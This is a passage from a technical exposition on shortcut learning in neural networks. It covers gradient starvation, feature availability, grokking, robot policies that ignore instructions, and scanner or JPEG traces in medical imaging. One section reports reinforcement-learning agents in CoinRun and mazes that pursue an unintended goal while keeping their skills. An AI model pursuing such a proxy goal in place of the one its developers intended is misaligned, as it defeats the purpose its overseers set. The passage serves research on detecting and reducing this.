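At the start, $m$ is near 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once a fast-learning shortcut has raised $m$ to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The factor multiplies the updates to every weight, including those that would have learned the intended cue, so the network almost stops learning from that cue even though it is still in every image. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, in wide networks that behave approximately like linear models, when two features overlap in the examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

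Their simplest demonstration used two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, and the network separated the crescents by the horizontal coordinate alone. Training for longer, or with any of several standard regularisation methods, did not restore the curved boundary.

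They also used coloured handwritten digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them. Standard training gave 23.7% test accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. A penalty on large outputs, which stops $m$ from growing and so keeps the error signal from vanishing, raised this to 68.4%. When only colour was available, the penalised network still used it, so the penalty had let the network learn shape as well as colour.

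That fits the starvation account, but Pezeshki and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test conditions, which a developer normally can't do. Colour was also the better predictor in the training data, so relying on it was reasonable. Starvation can also be useful when the first feature remains reliable, because the network is then less likely to fit weak features that would cause overfitting.

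### When an easy feature outweighs a better one

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated two properties of a feature that earlier experiments had often mixed. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature points to the right label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

In one study, researchers generated datasets of 3,200 training examples, each with 100 input numbers that encoded two noisy features, an intended cue and a shortcut. The cue was right 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the shortcut was right, up to the same rate, and how large it was relative to the cue. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, using a bias score from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the network relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does. When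 both features were equally predictive, networks favoured the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive, and one such network scored 0.53. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the cue and right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased towards it.

Linear models showed little of this bias, unlike in the two-feature example, because the two features in these datasets sometimes disagreed. The data therefore determined how much weight each feature should have, and a linear model can offset an input that is ten times larger with a weight that is ten times smaller. Size affects which feature a linear model relies on only when the features never disagree. In nonlinear networks, size mattered even when the features sometimes disagreed.

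Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate trade-off between a feature's size and its reliability for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's size and $\mu$ is the distance of the class average from the decision boundary, in units of the noise. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 60% of the time has $\mu \approx 0.25$. The network would therefore be more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 60% of the time once it was about five times as large as the 90% feature. The derivation assumes little noise, so I would not rely on the exact figure.

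In images, a feature's size is how much of the picture it covers. When Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They found something similar in Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that mostly show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

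*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. The measure can also miss shortcuts that the network learns later when the data contain several. Architecture and learning rate also affect which patterns a network relies on. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted artificial marks in images and found that convolutional networks relied on them less completely at lower learning rates. Vision transformers without information about position ignored the real content almost entirely. The learning-rate result agrees with a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, which associates large learning rates with simple patterns shared across many examples.

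### Memorised exceptions

Real datasets usually contain a few counterexamples, such as a waterbird photographed on land. In the two-feature model, one counterexample ruled out the shortcut. But in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that a large network can memorise the counterexamples and keep using the shortcut.

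Researchers trained models of increasing size on three datasets: Waterbirds, synthetic data, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up under 1% of CelebA's training images, so a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The researchers grouped examples by label and shortcut together, and gave the rare groups extra weight in training. Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group.

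| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The small models could not fit every training example. The large ones fitted them all, including the exceptions, but still failed on new examples of the same kind.

Gradient descent tends towards small weights, so it favours the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorise. A model memorises an example by putting weight on its incidental details, the same mechanism that makes benign overfitting possible, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 examples, a shortcut gives the wrong answer for 50 and the intended cue, which is noisier, gives the wrong answer for 160. A model would have to memorise 50 examples if it used the shortcut and 160 if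 it used the cue, so training favours the shortcut. If the shortcut had 300 counterexamples instead of 50, training would favour the cue.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models with many noise features. If the model uses the shortcut, the squared size of its weights grows with the number of counterexamples, and if it uses the cue, with the total number of examples. When fewer than about one in 2,000 examples were counterexamples and the shortcut was much less noisy than the cue, a sufficiently large model had a worst-group error of at least two thirds.

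In their simulations, however, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error when there were equal numbers of examples and counterexamples. The same was true when the shortcut carried no information. Small models did better only if the shortcut was at least as informative as the cue and rare groups were given the extra weight. Without that weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Large linear models that fit every training example learn the same rule with or without it.

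If 1% of the examples in a small dataset of 250 are counterexamples, there are only two or three of them, and a network can easily memorise those.

### The same training with a different random seed

Training also involves chance, because networks start from random weights and see the examples in random order. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes both. D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed in 2020 that changing only the seed can produce models that have nearly equal held-out scores but perform differently on stress tests, which probe particular changes in the input. They found this effect, which they called underspecification, in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

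In a 2019 paper, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on the same sentence pairs, changing only the random seed. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs of the same kind, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on the two sentences sharing the same words will answer that it does.

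Ye and colleagues say that small datasets are often underspecified and that the model then learns the simplest hypothesis. The BERT results seem to fit this description less well, because if one rule were clearly simplest, all 100 runs should have found it.

The two-feature model shows how both can be true, since the outcome depends mainly on the seed when the starting weights are large and on the bias towards the shortcut when they are small. Gradient descent only moves the weights along $(1, 5)$, so it leaves any part of the starting weights at right angles to that direction unchanged. Every run still satisfies $w_1 + 5w_2 = 1$ and gives the same answers on all data where the features agree. When the shortcut flips, the output is $2w_1 - 1$, which is correct only if $w_1$ is above one half. If the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, about 32%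 of runs are correct on the flipped data. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about one in a million is.

### Grokking

A network that has memorised its training set can sometimes learn the general rule if training continues. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named this grokking in 2022, after seeing networks fit small sets of arithmetic problems long before they could solve new ones.

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one such network in 2023. Its task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on about 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs. After roughly 1,400 passes through the data, it had memorised the training pairs but still did poorly on the others. Its answers to those improved sharply only after about 9,000 passes, and it eventually solved nearly all of them.

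Inside the network they found a procedure based on trigonometry. It represents each number $a$ as a position on a circle, using $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$, where $\omega$ is a whole-number multiple of $2\pi/113$. It then combines the two inputs through the identity

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

and the matching one for the sine. Finally it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. With one value of $\omega$ the right answer could beat its closest rival by only about 0.0015, but the network added the scores for five values, which widens the gap. Removing these five components ruined its answers, whereas removing the others did no harm.

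Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, helps explain the delay. A memorised table needs more weight for every example it stores, while the trigonometric procedure needs about the same amount however many pairs there are. Nanda and colleagues found that the procedure grew gradually during the long period when test results looked flat. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised table. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their network did not generalise.

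The same comparison of weight sizes also explains why dataset size matters. In 2023 Varma and colleagues predicted a critical size below which memorising needs smaller weights than generalising, and confirmed it in experiments. A network that had already generalised went back to memorising when they continued training it on a dataset below that size. Well above the critical size, training and test accuracy rise almost together.

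Later work has revised parts of this account. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that small changes in the architecture or starting weights can lead networks to learn a different procedure for the same addition task, so the one Nanda and colleagues found is not the only general solution. That year, Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without weight decay. They attributed the delay to the network barely changing its internal features at first and adapting them to the task only later. In 2025, Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic caused some failures to grok without regularisation. After they corrected for these errors, the networks generalised without weight decay. DeMoss and colleagues, also in 2025, measured how far they could compress a network during training and found that its complexity rose as it memorised and fell as it generalised.

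Grokking gets rid of memorisation but should not be expected to remove shortcuts. The test pairs in these experiments come from the same addition table as the training pairs, and no wrong rule with small weights fits the whole table. When such a rule does fit the data, weight decay can move the model towards it. In the two-feature example, a model that starts at $(1, 0)$ already uses only the intended cue and makes no errors. With a little weight decay, further training moves it close to $(1/26,\ 5/26)$, where the shortcut supplies nearly all of the output.

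## How the variety of the examples changes the rule that is learned

A model can learn less from a thousand near-copies of one example than from a hundred examples that differ. Suppose the metal marker agrees with the label in all of a thousand X-ray images, but predicts the wrong label in 30 of a hundred images from hospitals with different habits. Under Marty and colleagues' measure of description length, correcting the marker rule's errors takes no bits for the thousand images and about 88 bits for the hundred.

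The 30 images are counterexamples, and variety helps mainly by producing counterexamples. They also have to differ from one another. If all 30 were frames of one video, a network could memorise them almost as easily as a single image and keep using the marker for everything else.

### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding it for good results. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts differed, but the coin always stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored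 it and ran to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. One agent, trained to reach a coin in a video game, could still deal with enemies and obstacles when the coin was moved. Those had varied from level to level during training. The coin's position had not, so "reach the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the same reward.

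The rules "run right" and "go to the wall" also both fitted every training level. To test which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. However, the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's actions and its critic's estimates therefore followed different unintended rules, though both were learned from the same levels.

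The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed at random in a growing share of the levels. At 2%, the agents were already much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped more. But that 2% amounts to 2,000 counterexamples in 100,000 levels and would be only five in a dataset of 250.

Moving the coin a short way in every level can also teach agents to seek the coin itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins everywhere. Mazes required more variation. The goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and Langosco and colleagues had to vary its position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location.

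Later work has shown that 2% isn't a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied the share of counterexample levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents pursued the unintended goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. The original CoinRun experiment did not try any share between 0 and 2%.

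Their theory explains why rare counterexamples have so little effect. If the reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that fails completely on a share $\alpha$ of levels and plays the rest perfectly has an average reward at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce an agent with the unintended goal.

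Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training more often on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on the counterexamples, so the procedure repeats them. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked with 1% counterexamples. In a harder game with keys and chests, the most flexible version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible reward from past attempts. Repeating levels cannot help if none of them is a counterexample.

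The order of training also affects what a model learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object first and then another. They tested each agent in 276 mazes containing two objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object, an effect that resembles gradient starvation. Varied examples may therefore help more if they are present from the start than if they are introduced after long training on uniform ones. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments changed the goal between stages, not the variety of the examples.

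It is also hard to guess which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem, which matched the original line in colour but not shape, 89% of the time.

### A threshold in data diversity

For one small task, theorists have worked out how much variety a model needs. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied transformers that read a sequence in which a special trigger token appears twice. The model has to predict what follows the second trigger, which is always the token that followed the first. If X is the trigger, the sequence

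k m X b r q X

continues with b.

In every training sequence, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. Call this number $\ell$, which is 2 in the example. The answer is then at position $\ell + 2$, exactly halfway between the first token and the second trigger, which is at position $2\ell + 3$. A model can get every training sequence right with a positional shortcut that copies the halfway token.

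The other solution is an induction head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and an induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current token and copies whatever came after it. The two solutions differ on uneven sequences such as

k X b m r q X,

where the shortcut gives m and the induction head correctly gives b.

Training builds up both solutions at once, as links in the model's attention. Every sequence strengthens the induction head's link, which leads from the trigger to the token after its earlier appearance. The shortcut needs a different link for each length, from position 7 to position 4 when $\ell = 2$, from 9 to 5 when $\ell = 3$, and so on. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with length $\ell$, the link for that length has a strength of roughly $q_\ell/\ell$. The division by $\ell$ arises because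 an untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so each token in a longer sequence gets less of it. The max-sum ratio compares the strongest positional link with the total, which is the strength of the induction link:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

A low ratio means diverse data. If all sequences have the same length, $R = 1$. With six lengths in equal shares, $R$ is about 0.27 for lengths 3 to 8 and about 0.20 for lengths 10 to 15. The second value is lower because the values of $q_\ell/\ell$ are closer together for lengths 10 to 15.

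When there are $N$ different trigger tokens, the induction head needs a link for each, and each link gets only $1/N$ of the strength. The threshold for $R$ is therefore of order $1/N$. More precisely, Kawata and colleagues proved that the trained model gets every uneven sequence right when $R$ is below a lower threshold of this order, and fails on some when $R$ is above an upper threshold of the same order.

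If there are five triggers, the threshold is 1/5, and all lengths from 1 up are equally common, it takes 83 different lengths to reach the threshold. If the equally common lengths start at 5 instead, eight are enough. If each length's frequency is proportional to the length, the five lengths from 1 to 5 are enough, because $q_\ell/\ell$ is then the same for all of them. Kawata and colleagues showed that this last distribution reaches a ratio of $1/N$ with the least computation per sequence.

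Adding sequences with the same mix of lengths leaves $R$ unchanged. The first version of the theorem assumes unlimited data, and even then a model trained on too few lengths learns the shortcut. A second version gives the same result for finite samples if they are large enough.

Variety works differently here than in CoinRun, because no training sequence contradicts the halfway rule. The model can store that rule only as a separate link for each length, so every new length adds a link, and simplicity bias then favours the induction head. A model that could represent "halfway" as a single link might keep the shortcut. Kawata and colleagues leave other ways of encoding position to future work.

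The proofs cover a one-layer transformer whose input already includes the identity of the previous token, after a single large training step for each of its two weight matrices. Experiments with this model on 8,192 training sequences agreed with the theory. Accuracy on uneven sequences rose with the range of lengths, and more triggers required a wider range. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training, which was tested but not covered by the proofs, also moved from the shortcut to the correct answers as the lengths became more varied, though less sharply.

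### Robots that read the task from the scene

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many policies train on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded episodes from separately collected sub-datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task was in one sub-dataset and the Coke task only in another, so the policies were probably basing their movements on how the scene looked and not on the instruction.

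A short derivation in *APT* (2026) explains why ignoring the instruction can cost so little. Write $v$ for the image, $c$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The instruction can reduce the uncertainty about the action by at most the uncertainty that the image leaves about the instruction:

$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, c) \le H(c \mid v).$$

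If each scene in the training data goes with only one instruction, a policy that ignores instructions can do as well on those scenes as one that follows them, however many episodes there are. Tests on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, are consistent with this. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that all the policies it examined still performed well after the researchers removed the instructions.

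To measure how varied a sub-dataset is, Xing and colleagues converted the first image of each episode into a list of numbers with pretrained image networks and scaled each list to length 1. For two randomly drawn lists $x$ and $y$, the diversity score is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\right]},$$

where $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The exponential is close to 1 for near-identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. A thousand near-copies therefore score about 1, and a hundred clearly different images score about 100. For disparity, the researchers used pairs from different sub-datasets, and they measured fragmentation by dividing disparity by diversity. The 27 sub-datasets they examined were much less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, a robot dataset whose makers had aimed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude.

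They also calculated how strongly two sub-datasets link the viewpoint to the task when they have neither in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link is

$$\frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within each sub-dataset. With one viewpoint and one task in each, $C = 0$ and the link is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four tasks in each, $C = 8$ and the link falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, which is one bit of information about the task in both cases. Variety within the sub-datasets only makes that bit a smaller part of what there is to learn, whereas using the same viewpoints equally often in both would remove it.

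In controlled experiments on LIBERO, the training data paired one set of object positions with one range of camera angles and another set with another range. The researchers then tested three policies with the pairs swapped. When the ranges were narrow or far apart, the policies relied completely on the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually led to some successes. More object positions also helped the two policies that read instructions, but not the third, which used images alone. The policies stopped following the camera angle before they could do the task, so a policy could improve while its success rate stayed at zero.

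Adding viewpoints made performance worse when tasks did not share them. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten this way, one policy's success on swapped pairs of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The viewpoint now identified the task exactly, even though the data looked more varied.

The researchers also fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real arm with two cameras. In the training data, each camera showed only one object, always paired with the same instruction. The researchers then tested the robot by pairing an instruction with the other camera's viewpoint, and people rated how far the viewpoint led it to do the wrong task.

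| Fine-tuning data | Reliance on viewpoint | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One object per camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object linked the two sub-datasets. Its demonstrations showed the robot that the same task can appear from either viewpoint, but they did not include the swapped pairs from the test. Having more demonstrations may explain some of the gain. However, the generated views helped a good deal without any new demonstrations, so the extra demonstrations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Swapping objects between images by computer also reduced reliance on the scene.

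### Where to spend a few extra examples

Someone who can collect only a few more examples should choose combinations that the dataset lacks. In the diffraction study, if strong background always came with a large share of β, a few patterns with strong background and little β would help more than many typical ones. If the laboratory got a second detector, measuring the full range of samples on both would link the two sets of data, as the third object did. Using the new detector only for samples rich in β would add variety but also create a new shortcut.

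There is no reliable figure for how many counterexamples are enough. The shares of 1%, 2% and 10% come from games in which a program can generate as many levels as the researchers want. In a dataset of 250, even 10% is only 25 examples.

Some missing combinations are hard to obtain. For example, a cold sample of the alloy with a large share of β may be difficult to make. One can give a robot a different instruction in the same scene, but *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) points out that there may be no demonstration of what the robot should then do. Xing and colleagues recommend holding constant whatever is inessential or hard to vary and systematically varying the rest. A small laboratory could use one detector at one setting and accept that the model may not work on any other.

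Variety in the examples helps a model only with the features that vary. The agent trained on 100,000 CoinRun layouts learned to handle new layouts but not coins in new places. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, fine-tuned policies on 500 simulated demonstrations per task and then tested them with three to five unrelated objects on the table. On a stacking task, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, fell from 94% to 61%. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), more data reduces shortcuts in robot policies only when it introduces the relevant variation. Developers therefore have to know or guess which variation is relevant, and new examples will often still contain a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

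## Predictive signals that people do not see

### Weak traces spread over many pixels

Missing variation in a dataset is especially hard to notice when people cannot see the shortcut. Two photographs can look identical to a person, yet a model can identify the cameras that took them by adding up thousands of differences that are each too small to see.

Suppose two scanners produce images of 10,000 pixels. At each pixel, their average brightness differs by a tenth of a standard deviation of that pixel's random variation. Some pixels are slightly brighter on the first scanner and others slightly darker, so overall brightness is the same. A single pixel identifies the scanner correctly about 52% of the time. But if the pixels vary independently, a sum that counts each one with the right sign separates the two scanners by

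$$0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$$

standard deviations and is almost never wrong.

A model has to learn those signs from examples, but it doesn't need many. With 125 images from each scanner, the typical error in the estimated difference at one pixel is about 0.13 standard deviations, which is larger than the difference itself. A sum of the pixels weighted by these estimates still separates the scanners by about 6 standard deviations and identifies the scanner for 99.9% of new images. Neighbouring pixels in real images vary together, which makes adding them up less effective, though real images also tend to have far more pixels.

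Some of these traces are invisible by design. JPEG compression, for example, divides a picture into small blocks and rounds off the fine detail that people are least likely to notice, which leaves regular patterns in the pixel values.

A trace that a model can detect becomes a shortcut only if it also helps predict the label. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues call these properties detectability and utility, and their dataset-auditing tool G-AUDIT measures both.

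### Camera traces in vision encoders

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the features of many encoders reveal how a picture was taken and processed. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between camera settings and subject matter. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds differ from pictures of kitchens in exposure time.

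Predictive signals can be only weakly linked to the image class. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.047 between JPEG settings and image class in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger one. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to traces of JPEG compression. Because the two versions differ in other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

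Researchers defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one at random to each ImageNet class, and recompressed the training images. A chosen share of the images got their class's settings, and the rest got random ones. When the share was zero, the trained network's features contained almost no information about the settings. As the share grew, the features contained more, and when the link between class and settings was strong, the network became worse at classifying ordinary test images. However, its accuracy rose on test images recompressed by the same scheme as the training set. A conventional held-out test would therefore have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

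To see whether the traces affected answers, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by the training images with the most similar features. In one condition, only training images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG settings. In the other, only images of the wrong classes did. The measure of distraction is the gap between the two accuracies,

$$|A_{\text{correct class shares settings}} - A_{\text{wrong classes share settings}}|,$$

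which is zero if compression has no effect on the answers. The gap widened as the link in the training data got stronger. A similar measure for cameras also rose when the team trained encoders on LAION subsets in which camera settings and topics were more closely linked.

Although the researchers had manipulated only the JPEG settings, the features also revealed more about resizing, camera make and aperture. The network had apparently learned to preserve fine pixel detail in general. That would also explain why countermeasures aimed at one trace reduced others.

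One countermeasure is to blur training images, vary their colours and turn some grey. This raised a network's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. The other countermeasure adds one linear layer to a trained encoder. A classifier repeatedly predicts the JPEG settings from the layer's output, and the layer is adjusted to make those predictions fail while keeping its output close to the original features. With the layer, accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same or rose slightly. On images unlike the training data, the most sensitive encoders improved the most, but the layer sometimes harmed DINOv2, which was already relatively insensitive.

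Removing the traces also has a drawback, because networks trained with strong JPEG links were better at telling computer-generated images from real ones, a task for which fine pixel detail is the intended cue.

### Photoacoustic scanners of the same model

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body. Tissue absorbs the light, warms, expands slightly and gives off ultrasound, which a computer turns into an image. The technique is new and its datasets are small, so researchers will want to pool images from several hospitals. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined four scanners of the same commercial model and found differences in laser energy and sensor noise, among other things. One scanner had broken sensors that left streaks in the image, and on another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

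The researchers had images of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Each image came from one of two such scanners. A model's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Networks identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0, even after the researchers had corrected the images for broken sensors, mistimed sensors, background noise and differences in depth. Networks given only a patch 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, reached an AUC of 0.98 with all the recorded wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

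Bender and colleagues then trained networks to recognise the disease, using training sets that varied in how strongly scanner was associated with health. They measured this association with the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. If half the people are ill and each scanner is used for half the people, a phi of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of the people on one scanner are ill and 75% on the other are healthy.

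Networks trained at that level did well on test images with the same association, but got steadily worse as the association weakened and reversed. On a balanced test set, the share of healthy people they classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between the scanners, with a wide confidence interval of 19 to 75. Some bias was visible at a phi of 0.25. At a phi of 1, the networks relied entirely on the scanner, and attribution maps highlighted an arc of machine noise. Networks trained on balanced data treated the two scanners about equally.

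The scanner was also much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77. That difference probably made the networks more likely to learn the shortcut, as simplicity bias would predict. After the data were balanced, the scanner no longer helped predict the disease, but the early layers of networks trained on those data still encoded it. Stojnić and colleagues found something similar in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, where information about JPEG settings rose in the middle layers and fell in later ones.

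The patient images came from two different versions of the same scanner model, so machines of the same version may be harder to tell apart. A single scanner can also produce this problem. If a hospital images its healthy volunteers first and its patients a year later, any sensors that failed in between will predict disease.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on microscope slides of soft-tissue tumours and found that differences between slide scanners were a dominant cause of lost accuracy.

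### Race in X-rays and demographic patterns in tissue

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treated as a social rather than biological category. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also worked on data from hospitals outside the training set.

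The team then looked for the source of the signal. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, hardly affected the predictions. In most cases a ninth of the image was almost as informative as all of it. The predictions remained accurate even after the team filtered out everything except fine texture, which left no recognisable anatomy.

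These results rule out several simple explanations but don't provide another. Gichoya and colleagues argued that differences in equipment were not the explanation, because networks trained on images from one hospital and one type of machine also worked. But William Lotter reported in 2024 that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence such predictions, and that correcting for differences in these settings reduced a known tendency to underdiagnose some groups. Part of the signal that seems to come from the patient may therefore come from how staff took the X-ray.

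*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well to other institutions, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The X-ray result may therefore not hold for every kind of medical image.

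*Drop the shortcuts* (2024) found that models trained to find disease in chest X-rays and brain scans can use demographic patterns as a shortcut.

*Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, by Caruso, describes evidence of such an effect in cancer pathology, which Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues at Harvard Medical School published in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025. The team tested four models on tissue slides from 20 types of cancer and found unequal accuracy across race, gender or age groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

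Yu and colleagues proposed three causes for the differences in accuracy between groups. First, some groups contributed fewer slides, so the models had less to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy sometimes differed between groups with similar numbers of slides. Second, some cancers are more common in certain groups, and the models were better at diagnosing them in those groups. Third, the models may detect hidden effects of gene mutations on tissue and use them as a shortcut to identify the type of cancer. This shortcut is based on real biology, but it works less well in groups where those mutations are rarer.

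The team also developed a training method called FAIR-Path. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar features to examples that should be treated as alike and different features to examples that should not. FAIR-Path emphasised differences between cancers and played down differences between demographic groups. Disparities fell by around 88%. Disparities can also shrink because a model becomes less accurate for the group it used to do better on, so the reduction is useful only if accuracy holds up in every group.

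Mass General Brigham's *Researchers reduce bias in pathology AI algorithms using foundation models* describes an earlier study in which the conventional correction of giving more weight to underrepresented groups reduced bias only marginally. Models pretrained on large datasets reduced it more, although gaps remained.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling argued for suspicion of predictive signals that people do not see. They trained a standard image network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee X-ray could not plausibly show. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

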